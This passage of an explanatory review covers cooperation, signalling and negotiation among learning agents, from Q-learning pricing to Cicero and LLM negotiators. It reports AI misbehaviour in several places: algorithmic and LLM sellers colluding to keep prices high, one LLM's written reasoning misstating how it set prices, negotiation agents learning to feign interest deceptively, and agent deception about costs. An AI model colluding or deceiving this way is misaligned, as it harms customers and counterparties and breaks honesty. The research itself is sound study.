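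Suppose Bob can give up 1 point so that Alice gets 3. Giving is worth −1 + 3p points to him, where p is the probability that Alice is a reciprocator, so he gives if p is above 1/3. He starts with p at 1/2 and splits the rest equally between Alice being selfish and being altruistic, so he gives if he moves first. But if Alice moves first and keeps her point, and players make mistakes 2.5% of the time, p falls to about 2.5% and Bob gives nothing.

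If Bob had kept his own point first, the same action by Alice would tell him much less, because a Reciprocator would also refuse to help someone who seemed selfish. To interpret her action, Bob has to consider what she believes about him. The agent avoids an endless regress of beliefs about beliefs by working out what anyone who had seen the moves both players saw would believe. Tit-for-tat cannot distinguish a Reciprocator's refusal from a selfish player's.

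Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues let different types of player compete in simulated evolution, where types that earned more became more common. In one set of simulations, the payoffs and options changed with every interaction, so players could not use tit-for-tat. Reciprocators became the most common type when pairs met three or more times. When pairs met nine times, reciprocators did better than selfish players as long as fewer than 30% of actions were mistakes.

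In the ordinary repeated dilemma, Reciprocators competed with tit-for-tat, extortion strategies and several other fixed rules, and were the most common type under nearly all the conditions tested. They also sustained cooperation when mistakes were too frequent, or the benefit of cooperating too small, for the fixed rules to sustain it alone. They could cooperate with players they would never meet again by watching how those players treated others. But when players misperceived 7.5% or more of what they watched, selfish players won.

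This is good evidence that a theory of mind is useful when situations vary, as the third step of the argument for the intentional view predicted. It doesn't show that the theory of mind alone produces the cooperation, because the agents also care about each other's payoffs. In Albarracin and colleagues' experiment, agents that learned about their co-players but cared only about themselves still defected. The Reciprocators' initial beliefs also included every type of player in the tournament, so they had a grain of truth. None of their competitors could learn, so a contest with learners like those of Weis and colleagues would be a harder test. A learner might discover how to pass for a Reciprocator and defect when it was safe.

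### Sellers that keep prices high

Cooperation among learners can harm others, as when competing firms cooperate at their customers' expense. Firms that set prices face much the same dilemma as the two Cournot firms that chose quantities, except that a firm defects by undercutting the others.

The best-known experiments use Q-learning, a model-free method. Each seller keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from every price it could charge, given the prices in the last round. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another at random. After each round, it moves the estimate for the price it charged towards that round's profit plus the discounted value of the highest estimate given the new prices. The table contains no forecast of the rival's next price.

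In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported that such sellers learned to keep prices above the competitive level in simulated markets. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, its rival cut prices too, and both then gradually raised them again. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) cites this work as evidence that pricing algorithms can sustain collusion without explicit communication. Foerster and colleagues' naive learners also remembered the last round and took later rewards into account, but they ended up at the competitive outcome. So whether model-free learners cooperate depends on the learning rule and the game as well as on what they can remember.

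High prices are harder to sustain with more firms. Suppose N firms sell the same product and share a monopoly profit of 36 per round. A firm that slightly undercuts the others earns almost 36 once, and then nothing if a permanent price war follows. A firm that keeps to the high price earns 36/N in every round, which is worth 36/(N(1 − δ)) if each round counts δ times as much as the one before. Keeping to the high price is better if δ is at least 1 − 1/N. The threshold is 0.5 for two firms, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, the extra profit shrank with three or four firms but did not disappear.

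Retaliation also becomes less precise with more than two players. An agent with only one opponent knows whom to punish, but a seller that responds to one rival's price cut by lowering its own price also hurts the rivals who kept theirs high. For this reason, *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026), which builds an agent that models its opponent to sustain cooperation, is limited to two players.

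Critics doubt that Q-learning sellers pose much threat in real markets. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports the objections that these sellers often need long training and that competitors may be able to exploit them. A firm would presumably switch off an algorithm that lost money for years while it experimented.

Researchers also disagree about whether the sellers punish each other. A seller might keep its price high because undercutting would start a price war, or because it wrongly estimates that undercutting doesn't pay. It could make this mistake if it last tried a low price while its rival was still experimenting with low prices too. It would have earned little, recorded a low value in its table and seldom tried a low price again. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher can fix the rival's strategy and let the seller go on learning. If the seller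 finds that it can earn more in the long run by undercutting, the rival's retaliation was not what kept the price up. The price war that follows when researchers force a seller to cut its price is evidence of punishment, but not proof, because a seller might respond to an unfamiliar situation with a low price for other reasons.

LLM sellers don't need long training in a particular market, and a firm can instruct them in ordinary language. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine LLMs as sellers in markets with two or three firms. Some kept prices above the competitive equilibrium, and one did so in both the two-firm and three-firm markets. But *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* points out that studies of pricing algorithms usually test identical or nearly identical agents against each other, while real competitors may use different models, instructions and information.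 They may also differ in patience. In the example with two firms, a seller with a δ below 0.5 would undercut its rival however patient the rival was.

Lee and Park also compared the models' written reasoning with how they set prices. The most collusive model's reasoning was accurate about its intention to cooperate but inaccurate about how it arrived at its prices. Q-learning sellers can also keep prices high, and they produce no statement of intention, so collusion doesn't require one. Such a statement can still help an observer predict which sellers will collude.

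## Does communication require intentions?

Sellers can keep prices high without communicating, but the parties to a supply contract or a treaty have to tell each other things. In the catering case, the supplier's agent may write that vegetable prices have gone up. One tradition in philosophy holds that such a message has meaning only because of what its sender intends. Game theorists and machine learning researchers have since shown that rewards alone can give signals a use, at least when sender and receiver want the same thing.

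### Meaning as a recognised intention

In *Meaning* (1957), the philosopher Paul Grice compares two uses of the verb "to mean". Spots can mean measles, and three rings on a bus bell can mean that the bus is full. The spots don't mean measles if the patient doesn't have measles, but the three rings still mean "full" even if the conductor is mistaken. Grice calls the meaning of the spots natural and the meaning of the rings non-natural, and tries to explain the non-natural kind.

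In Grice's view, communication takes more than a learned association. Many people put on a tail coat when they are about to go to a dance, and anyone who sees them can conclude that they are going, but they haven't told anyone so by putting on the coat. Wanting someone to form a belief is not enough either. A person who leaves another man's handkerchief at the scene of a murder wants the detective to suspect that man, but has not told the detective anything.

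Grice finds the missing element by comparing a photograph with a drawing. If Mr X sees a photograph of his wife with another man, he will be suspicious even if nobody meant him to see it. A drawing of the same scene will make him suspicious only if he thinks the artist is informing him and not just doodling. Grice concludes that to mean something by an utterance is to intend it to produce an effect in an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. The recognition must also give the audience a reason to respond, not merely cause the response, so a grunt that made someone blush automatically would mean nothing.

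An invoice from a vegetable wholesaler works like the photograph, because the customer's agent would believe the invoice even if it had found it by accident. The sentence "our costs have gone up" works like the drawing. To mean it in Grice's sense, the supplier's agent must have an intention that it also intends the customer's agent to recognise. This requires a sophisticated theory of mind, and two networks that merely exchange useful numbers don't meet that requirement. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication*, rival accounts start instead from the function of expressions or from social norms.

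### Conventions and common knowledge

Grice says little about how a speaker and a hearer come to rely on the same words. People can't have agreed on the first words, since they would have needed words to agree. David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), answers that a convention doesn't require an agreement. It is a regular way of solving a recurring coordination problem, and people keep to it because they expect others to.

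Lewis's example of signalling comes from the American Revolution. The sexton of a Boston church sees how the British are coming and hangs one lantern in the belfry if they come by land and two if by sea. Paul Revere sees the lanterns and warns people accordingly. The opposite code would work just as well, so each man's choice depends on what he expects the other to do.

On Lewis's fuller definition, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), a regularity is a convention if everyone follows it, expects everyone else to follow it, and prefers that everyone follow it if nearly everyone does. The same preference must hold for some alternative regularity they could have followed instead. All of this must be common knowledge, which means roughly that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A population uses a language if it has a convention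 of being truthful and trusting in that language.

Critics think that this requires too much of the speakers. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagined an isolated people who believe that theirs is the only possible language, and argued that their language is still conventional. Honeybees are a harder case. A bee's waggle dance indicates the distance and direction of nectar, and other bees fly there. Lepore and Stone point out in *David Lewis on Convention* that bees can coordinate in this way without any expectations about one another. Lewis could say that the dance isn't a convention, but it still helps the bees collect nectar.

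### Two signals and four urns

*Communication and Representation* (2020) remarks that Lewis's model assumes a lot to get quite limited results, since his rational agents have many beliefs about one another but produce very simple signals. In 1996 the philosopher Brian Skyrms showed that natural selection can produce the same signals without rational choice. Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues showed in *Learning to signal* that learning from rewards can also produce them.

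Suppose the caterer delivers either soup or salad, each with probability 1/2. Before each delivery it sends signal A or signal B, neither of which has a meaning yet. The customer sees only the signal and lays out bowls or plates. Both succeed if the customer lays out bowls for soup or plates for salad.

The supplier has one urn for soup and one for salad, and each starts with one A ball and one B ball. The customer has an urn for each signal, with one "bowls" ball and one "plates" ball. Each side draws a ball at random from the urn that fits what it has seen, does what the ball indicates, and puts it back. After a success, each adds another ball of the kind it drew to the same urn. After a failure, nothing changes. The first four rounds might go like this:

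| Round | Delivery | Signal | Customer lays out | Chance of success in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Soup | A | Bowls | 51% |
| 2 | Salad | A | Bowls | 51% |
| 3 | Salad | B | Plates | 56% |
| 4 | Soup | A | Bowls | 59% |

After round 4, the soup urn holds three A balls and one B ball, and the customer's urn for A holds three "bowls" balls and one "plates" ball. The pair is therefore more likely to succeed with A for soup than with B, and each such success strengthens the association. Argiento and colleagues prove that the share of successful rounds approaches 100% with probability one. The pair is equally likely to end up with either code.

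The customer doesn't know that the supplier exists, let alone what it intends. But the proof requires two equally likely states, two signals and two acts. If soup comes 90% of the time, the customer can succeed in 90% of rounds by always laying out bowls. The supplier then gains nothing by making its signals informative, and while they are uninformative, the customer gains nothing by attending to them. Simulations by Argiento and colleagues suggest that learners can get stuck in this state. *Some dynamics of signaling games*, by Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, reports the same for evolving populations.

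Learners can also get stuck with signals that only partly work, even when all the dishes are equally likely. Suppose the caterer adds sandwiches to the menu and both sides add a third signal, C. The supplier may come to send A for both soup and salad, and either B or C for sandwiches. The customer then always gets sandwiches right but has to guess between soup and salad, so the pair succeeds in two rounds out of three. If the supplier alone started sending B for salad, the customer would take it to mean sandwiches. This is called partial pooling, because one signal covers several states. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (2011), prove that reinforcement learners end up in such states with positive probability. *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling* describes simulations in which populations got stuck less often when children made more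 errors in learning their parents' signals.

### Channels trained by gradients

A failure in the urn game gives the supplier no clue about which signal would have been better. In 2016, a year before the paper on LOLA, Jakob Foerster and colleagues published a way for one neural network to give another exactly this information. During training, the sender's message is a number m, and the receiver's error L depends on it. If θ is one of the sender's parameters, the sender adjusts it according to

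∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂m) × (∂m/∂θ).

The receiver's network calculates the first factor, which is how much its error would change if the message were slightly higher, and passes it back through the channel. After training, the agents exchange only discrete signals. One test was a riddle in which prisoners visit a room one at a time in random order and must work out when all of them have been there, communicating only by leaving a light on or off. Networks trained this way solved it for three prisoners.

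This communication is purely an exchange of data, and it works well because the two networks are trained together toward one goal. A supplier and its customer have different goals, so the supplier would be unlikely to let the customer's errors adjust what it says about its costs.

### What talk can convey when interests conflict

In 2018, Kris Cao and colleagues trained pairs of agents to divide a pool of items that the two agents valued differently. The agents could exchange formal proposals and strings of symbols with no preset meaning. Agents rewarded only for their own share learned to bargain through the proposals but made no effective use of the symbols. Prosocial agents, rewarded for the joint total, learned to use the symbols to find better divisions.

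The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel explained in 1982 why conflict of interest limits cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and not binding. Suppose the supplier's cost per meal will rise by between 0 and 100 cents, with every amount equally likely, and only the supplier knows the figure. The customer wants to pay exactly that much more per meal, and the supplier wants 10 cents more than that. If the customer believed precise figures, the supplier would overstate them by 10 cents. If the customer then subtracted 10 cents, the supplier would add 20, and so on, so the customer cannot trust any precise figure.

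A vaguer message can be credible. Suppose "small" stands for a rise below 30 cents and "large" for anything above. The customer responds to each with the average for that range, which is 15 cents for "small" and 65 for "large". A supplier whose costs rise by exactly 30 cents would like to get 40, and both responses miss that by 25. It prefers the response to "small" if its costs rise by less than 30 cents and the response to "large" if they rise by more, so it has no reason to lie. If the supplier wanted only 5 cents more than its costs rose, three different messages could be credible. If it wanted 25 cents or more on top, none could, and the customer would do best to ignore whatever the supplier says.

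Cao and colleagues' selfish agents may have failed to communicate for this reason, but their interests only partly conflicted, so some communication could have helped them. They may also have been stuck in the same situation as the caterer whose customer always lays out bowls, in which neither side gains by starting to communicate unless the other does too.

Conflicting interests don't always prevent communication among learners, even when no equilibrium allows it. Huttegger and colleagues describe a game with free signals in which the receiver wants to match its act to the state, which is either high or low, while the sender always prefers the act "high". In every equilibrium the signals convey no information, and the sender earns 0.48 on average. If the sender is honest and the receiver believes it, the sender earns 0.88, and if it deceives a trusting receiver, it earns 1. In a small population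 where successful strategies spread and new ones are very rare, honest signalling prevails 57% of the time. The gain from starting to communicate (0.40) is much larger than the gain from then lying (0.12), so the population moves to honesty more readily than away from it. The effect fades as the population grows.

Costs can also make signals credible, if only an honest sender can bear them. An employer can learn something from a qualification if it is too expensive for unqualified applicants to get. Learners may find uses for such signals that theorists have overlooked. In *Maynard Smith revisited*, reinforcement learners learned a rule under which the receiver helps only if it gets no signal.

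Researchers can easily mistake useless messages for communication. Ryan Lowe and colleagues warned in 2019 that a message may correlate closely with what the sender sees or does while the receiver ignores it. In simple games, they found agents whose messages predicted their own next moves but had no effect on the other player. Such a correlation therefore shows only that the sender is signalling. To test whether the message affects the receiver, a researcher has to replace it and check whether the receiver acts differently.

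### A model of the other's mind

Lőrincz, Gyenes and colleagues argued in *Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication* (2006) that when both agents are learning, they need to model each other's goals before they can agree on what signals mean. Their game is the soup game, except that each agent loses 1 point for a wrong guess and is penalized for sending a signal or listening to one.

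Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the speaker says X in states 1 and 2, and let q_X and q_Y be the probabilities that the listener guesses state 1 after hearing X and Y. If they communicate, each earns on average

(p₁ − p₂) × (q_X − q_Y)

before costs. This is 1 with a perfect code. But the agents start with all four probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6, so at first it is at most 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If a signal costs 0.1, the speaker loses by talking and the listener by listening, and both learn to stop before they have found a code.

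In simulations, agents that didn't model each other succeeded less often as the cost rose. Agents that had access to each other's rewards and modelled each other could succeed even at high costs. The simplest such speaker estimates how the listener reacts to each signal and sends the one more likely to produce the right guess. A more sophisticated speaker assumes that the listener will adapt to it, so it keeps to the signal it already favours. If both agents expect the other to adapt, neither does, and they agree only when their initial habits happen to match, which is about half the time.

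Calling a "mind model" necessary overstates this result. Skyrms's learners need no such model when signalling carries no penalty, and Lőrincz and colleagues report that ordinary learners can succeed if one agent keeps its habits fixed or if both receive the same reward. The simplest speaker's rule also needs only a count of the listener's past reactions and the speaker's own penalty for signalling, which is less than "mind model" suggests. The experiment therefore supports the predictive view better than the intentional one.

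More recent work reverses the order and has agents use messages to build a model. In *Decentralized Collective World Model for Emergent Communication and Coordination* (Nomura, Aoki and colleagues, 2025), two agents each see part of a scene and must draw a figure together. Each has its own explicit world model and no access to the other's internal states, which sets the method apart from Foerster's channel. Training rewards an agent for messages that resemble the other's message from the same moment and differ from its messages at other moments. Before acting, the agents swap their recent messages, and each uses whichever set better predicts what it has observed.

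When the agents' senses differed, they coordinated better than agents without messages, though not as well as a centralised system. Their messages also reflected the state of the environment more accurately when neither agent had access to the other's internals. Like Friston and colleagues' proposal for sharing beliefs, this method relies on a common goal. An agent that checks messages against its own observations would catch one that contradicts them, but not a lie about something only the sender can see.

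Engineers sometimes call the content of such messages an intention. In *Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making via Communication* (Ding, Su and colleagues, 2022), each agent uses a world model to predict what would happen if it moved first. The paper calls this forecast the agent's "intention", and the agents compare their forecasts' expected rewards to decide who chooses first. That agent then tells the others what it will do, and does it. The announcement is closer to an intention in Bratman's sense than the forecast is, because the others plan around it and the agent doesn't reconsider. However, all the agents share one reward, so none has an incentive to announce one action and take another.

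### What a partner already knows

LLM agents don't have to invent a code, since they start with a human language, but they struggle to work out what is worth saying or asking. In 2025, Yuxuan Li, Aoi Naito and Hirokazu Shirado gave groups of LLM agents problems in which the facts known to all members pointed to a wrong answer, and other facts were known to only one member. The groups found the right answer about 30% of the time, compared with about 81% for a single agent that had all the facts. The agents failed to consider what others might know but had not yet said, and agreed too early. Tim Davidson and colleagues found a similar gap that year when two agents each saw only part of a maze. Many models that solved mazes well alone did much worse in pairs.

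The agents in both studies had every reason to be open with one another, so conflict of interest can't explain the failures. LLMs can represent what someone else believes, as Prakash and colleagues' experiments with stories showed, but the agents apparently didn't use that ability to choose their messages. This fits the loose link between belief and action that *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* found in 2026. Both studies used models from 2025, and stronger ones may do better.

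### Questions, retractions and lies

In the soup game, signal A varies with the menu, and the customer reacts to it. If the supplier sends A before a salad, the round fails, and nothing in the urns distinguishes a mistake from a lie. Lepore and Stone observe that a signal of this kind means "do this" as much as "this is so". To ask "are you sure it's soup?", the customer has to separate these two meanings, because it is doubting a report rather than refusing a request.

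Handling a retraction requires more memory. If the supplier writes on Thursday that its Monday forecast was wrong, the customer has to undo whatever it concluded from that forecast and keep what it learned elsewhere. It therefore needs a record of who told it what, separate from its beliefs about the facts.

To lie, the supplier has to distinguish its own estimate of its costs from the one it wants the customer to have, but it doesn't need intentions of Grice's kind. A supplier's agent with a good predictive model could compare the replies it expects to "costs are up 10 cents" and "costs are up 30 cents", and send the more profitable message whether or not it is true. Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy, also bases its messages on predictions and plans. The customer can defend itself by working out what a supplier would say at each level of costs, given what the supplier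 stands to gain, as the receiver does in Crawford and Sobel's model. For this the customer needs to know the supplier's interests, but it doesn't need to assume that the supplier intends to be recognised as informing anyone.

Lewis notes that a man lying in Welsh is still using Welsh but violating its convention. The difference between such a violation and a malfunction matters in a treaty. Suppose a sensor at a missile base and a government's written declaration both report 90 missiles, but inspectors count 120. The other side will have the sensor repaired, but it will ask the government whether it knew the number was wrong. A corrected declaration is useful if the first was an honest mistake. But if the first was a lie, the correction may be one too, and the other side has to work out what the government was trying to achieve before it can tell when to believe its declarations.

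## Does negotiation require a model of the other side?

A bargainer's best offer depends on what the other side would accept, which usually only the other side knows. Economists therefore include beliefs about the other side in their models of bargaining, but this doesn't show that a program needs such beliefs to bargain well.

### A sealed-bid sale

In 1983 the economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a simple way to bargain. A buyer writes down a bid and a seller writes down an asking price, without seeing each other's number. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, they trade at the price halfway between the two. Otherwise they don't trade. The item is worth v to the buyer and costs the seller c. Each side knows its own figure and believes that the other's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

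Suppose the seller asks for 2c/3 + 1/4. From the buyer's point of view, the asking price is then equally likely to be anything from 1/4 to 11/12. If the buyer raises its bid b slightly, it makes a few more trades, each with a profit of v − b. But it also pays half of the increase in every trade that it would have made anyway. At the best bid, the gain equals the loss:

v − b = (b − 1/4)/2, which gives b = 2v/3 + 1/12.

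The same reasoning shows that the seller's rule is the best reply to this bid, so the two rules are in equilibrium.

If v is 0.8 and c is 0.5, the buyer bids 0.617, the seller asks for 0.583, and they trade at 0.60. If v is only 0.7, the buyer bids 0.55 and there is no deal, although both would have gained at any price between 0.5 and 0.7. They trade only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. On average, they get 84% of the possible gains from trade.

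The buyer's bid depends on its beliefs about the seller because the 1/4 in its calculation is the lowest asking price it thinks possible. If the buyer learned that the seller's costs were at least 0.5, and the seller kept to the same rule, the lowest possible asking price would be 7/12. A buyer with a value of 0.7 would then bid 0.66 instead of 0.55, and the trade that failed would go through.

A different procedure can't remove the problem entirely. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if both figures are private and independent, and each can lie anywhere in a range that overlaps with the other's, no procedure has an equilibrium in which

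- the two trade whenever the item is worth more to the buyer than to the seller,
- neither expects to lose by taking part, and
- nobody outside the deal puts in money.

The buyer and seller both gain by misstating their value and cost. This incentive would disappear if the buyer paid the seller's stated cost and the seller received the buyer's stated value, because what each side said would then affect whether they traded but not the price it faced. But someone would have to cover the difference between the two prices. When value and cost both range from 0 to 1, that difference averages 1/6, which equals the average total gain from trading.

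The bargainers in this theorem have correct beliefs about how likely each value and cost is. So a failure to agree doesn't show that either agent has a poor model of the other.

### Finding the bid by trial and error

A learner without any beliefs about costs could find the same bid. Suppose a buyer with a value of 0.8 meets a new seller every day, and the sellers all follow the rule above. Its average profit per day depends on its bid as follows:

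| Bid | Average profit |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.136 |
| 0.62 | 0.151 |
| 0.70 | 0.143 |
| 0.80 | 0.113 |

A program that tried different bids and recorded what each earned would settle near 0.62. The sellers' costs affect its records, but nothing in the program represents them. The program would need many trades because the differences in profit between bids are small, and it would have to start again if costs rose. An agent with a model of the sellers could work out the new bid as soon as it learned of the increase.

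If the sellers are learning too, the two sides may reach a different equilibrium. For example, they might settle on a price of 0.5, with buyers staying away if their value is lower and sellers if their cost is higher. This yields 75% of the possible gains. A buyer that had learned the rules of the other equilibrium, however well, would bid badly in this one. A program that played the board game Diplomacy had the same problem.

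### Diplomacy without messages

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Each turn, players negotiate privately in pairs, and then all submit their orders at the same time. One player's army can support another's attack, and players rarely get far without such help, but no promise is binding.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) studied the version of Diplomacy without messages. Its program, DORA, learned only from games against itself. Each turn, DORA considered a set of plausible orders for every player, used regret matching to approximate an equilibrium over those orders, and played its own part in that equilibrium.

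DORA beat top human players in a version for two players, with an average score of 87% over 26 games. In a balanced two-player game of pure conflict, an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, whoever the opponent is, so a player can do without a model of its particular opponent. (Such a model can still pay. DORA only approximated an equilibrium, and a program trained specifically to beat it won about 90% of the time.)

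In a seven-player game, equally good players would each score 14.3%. One DORA scored 11% against six copies of SearchBot, a program based on human games, but one SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six DORAs. Even when two DORAs had trained separately from different random starting points, one copy of either scored only 3% to 8% against six copies of the other.

Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to the need to coordinate. An attack and the order supporting it have to match exactly, and there are often several equally good ways to match them. Each group of players settles on its own habits, and a newcomer with different habits can't get help. DORA did predict the other players' moves, but as if they had learned to play the way it had. When the researchers instead started training from networks that had learned from human games, the resulting program scored 36% against six SearchBots.

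A follow-up paper, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), concludes that in games involving cooperation, self-play alone doesn't guarantee good results with people, even with unlimited computing power. The researchers therefore trained their program, Diplodocus, to play against itself while staying close to human play, and tested it in a 200-game tournament with people.

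### Cicero

Later in 2022, a team at Meta added conversation. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, presented Cicero, which combines a planner with a language model. During each negotiation period it works roughly as follows:

1. A network trained on human games predicts each player's orders from the board and from Cicero's conversations.
2. The planner adjusts these predictions, on the assumption that players also want to do well.
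3. Cicero chooses the orders that do best against the adjusted predictions, with a slight preference for orders that fit what it has said.
4. It forms an "intent", which consists of its own planned orders and the orders it would like the other player to give. It picks the latter from orders that the other player might plausibly give.
5. A language model trained on nearly 13 million messages between human players writes a message that fits the intent.
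6. Filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or would probably hurt Cicero's position.

Cicero repeats the planning whenever it sends or receives a message.

In the second step, the planner assumes that each player maximises

expected score − λ × (distance from the human-like prediction),

where the distance is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose the network gives Italy a 20% chance of breaking a promise, and breaking it would raise Italy's expected score by 5 percentage points. If λ is 0.3, the planner raises the probability only to 23%. If λ is 0.05 it becomes 40%, and if λ is 0.01 it becomes 97%. Cicero uses a range of values, because some players follow human habits closely and others look harder for an advantage. It never classifies a message as a lie. It asks how people usually act after such a conversation and whether this player would gain by acting differently.

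Cicero therefore has an explicit predictive model of the other players. It assumes they want a high score, so it doesn't have to infer their goals, but it does need to keep track of what they know. If it plans an attack with Austria, its forecast of France's moves mustn't depend on messages France hasn't seen. Bakhtin and colleagues solve this by predicting each player separately, using only that player's conversation with Cicero. This gives Cicero part of what a theory of mind would provide, without a separate record of anyone's beliefs.

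Cicero's intents are a kind of plan, but they aren't commitments in the sense used in theories of shared intention, since it can replace an intent after any message.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who weren't told that one of the players was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

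To find out what the intents contributed, the researchers had experts rate messages from three versions of the language model in 126 situations:

| The language model received | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

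The intents made the messages better, but these ratings don't measure how much the messages helped Cicero win.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of communication in 180 games of Diplomacy. All seven players were copies of Cicero, and only three could send messages. Those three gained about 0.2 more supply centres when they discussed their moves than when they sent each other random old messages, a difference within the margin of error. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8 supply centres.

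Copies of Cicero can predict each other fairly well without talking, so messages may matter more with people. But in 24 further games with people, Cicero won 20 even though it wasn't very persuasive. Its suggested moves changed human players' plans 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for suggestions between people. Players also suspected that 14.4% of its messages were lies, twice the rate for messages from people, although it seems to have broken its word less often than people did.

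Cicero's success is therefore better evidence of the value of predicting other players' moves than of any skill at influencing their beliefs. Its makers acknowledge that it didn't account for how a message would affect its relationships with other players over the rest of the game, and couldn't deliberately ask questions or reveal information to gain an advantage.

### Negotiation in a single network

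Five years before Cicero, Mike Lewis and colleagues built negotiators with no separate representation of intentions. In their paper "Deal or No Deal?" (2017), two agents divide a few books, hats and balls, which are worth different numbers of points to each agent. A single neural network learned from human conversations to produce the next words and the final division. The researchers then trained it further on the points it earned.

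The agents learned to negotiate, and some learned to feign interest in a worthless item so they could concede it later, though nobody had programmed them to deceive. But training them to score points also made their language drift from ordinary English, unless the researchers kept it close to the human examples.

The agents could negotiate without consulting their network's implicit model of the other side, but they did better when they used it to plan ahead. For each of several possible messages, the agent used its own network to simulate the rest of the conversation, including the other side's replies, and then sent the message with the best average result.

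### Language models at the table

General-purpose language models can now play full Diplomacy without special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, and larger models generally scored higher. Between 6% and 14% of orders contained errors. OpenAI's o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points when players could not exchange messages, but by only 0.65 when they could, a lead that could have been due to chance. Negotiation may therefore have reduced the stronger planner's advantage, though 20 games per model is a small sample.

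A competition run by MIT researchers suggests that an agent's manner also matters. People wrote instructions for negotiating agents, and the researchers scored how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth and dominance. According to *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), warmth was an important factor in success. Dominant agents got more for themselves when they reached a deal, but dominance had no significant effect on other outcomes. An agent can follow an instruction to be friendly without any idea of what the other side wants, so these results don't show whether the successful agents modelled their counterparts.

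Agents that buy and sell for people have made more basic mistakes. Zhu and colleagues found in 2025 that such agents sometimes exceeded their budgets or accepted unreasonable deals. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a small, 4-billion-parameter model as a buyer in a simulated marketplace. It revealed its budget or the highest price it would pay in 62% of its opening messages, and its first offer averaged 96% of that maximum. Stronger models do much better. On a scale where 1 is the best possible result, the small model scored 0.17, GPT-5.2 0.73 and the newer GPT-5.5 0.985.

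### Telling an agent what the other side wants

If agents bargain badly because they don't know what the other side wants, telling them should help. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tried this with language models negotiating the sale of a car. The contract had ten terms, including price, colour and warranty, which mattered to the two sides to different degrees. In some negotiations, the researchers gave one or both agents a ranked list of the other's priorities. A result of 0 means that an agent did no better than by walking away, and 1 is its ideal outcome:

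| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller the buyer's priorities helped the buyer. The seller's result fell, although with 100 negotiations per condition that drop could be due to chance. The agents had understood the information, since their written reasoning usually identified the other side's priorities correctly by the middle of the negotiation. But informed sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without asking for anything in return. When a seller gave up the car model or interior it preferred, the final price was hardly any higher than when the buyer gave up its preference. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much the two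 sides cared about price.

Cosentino and colleagues then required the agents to name something to give and something to ask for before each offer. This didn't make the deals more efficient, and among informed agents the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%.

Without such a list, agents' guesses can be poor. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 160 negotiations over five issues. On one issue both sides wanted the same outcome, as when an employer and a new employee prefer the same starting date. The agents reached a deal 96% of the time, but in 77% of those deals they missed the outcome both wanted, about as often as if they had picked at random from the deals acceptable to both.

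The model that answered for the negotiators correctly named the other side's top priority 51% of the time when asked afterwards, compared with 20% for guessing. It also tended to assume that others wanted what it wanted. The researchers showed the same transcripts to a reader with its own priorities and changed only those priorities. The reader was right 67% of the time when its priorities matched those of the negotiator it was judging, but 52% when they were reversed. A test in which everyone has similar preferences would therefore make a model's theory of mind look better than it is.

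Pairs with more accurate guesses reached only slightly better deals. The more accurate half of the pairs lost 20.0% of the value they could have shared, compared with 21.3% for the other half. The more accurate half also found the shared preference more often (27% against 19%). Li and colleagues measured the guesses after the deals, so they can't say whether better guesses caused the better results.

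### Training an agent to anticipate replies

Researchers have also tried prompting agents to use theory of mind as a step in their reasoning. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) reports that the effect of these prompts in ultimatum games varied by model.

Hua and colleagues compared prompting with training. They had their small model infer what the other side wanted, choose an action, and then predict the other side's response. In one version they only added instructions to do this. In another they trained the model on examples in which GPT-5.2 reasoned in this way, and as a control they trained it on examples that showed only the actions. These were the average results in four negotiation games:

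| Game | Untrained | Prompt only | Trained on actions | Trained on actions and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal | 0.589 | 0.575 | 0.580 | 0.596 |
| Camping supplies | 0.454 | 0.391 | 0.492 | 0.512 |
| Craigslist prices | 0.295 | 0.225 | 0.445 | 0.552 |
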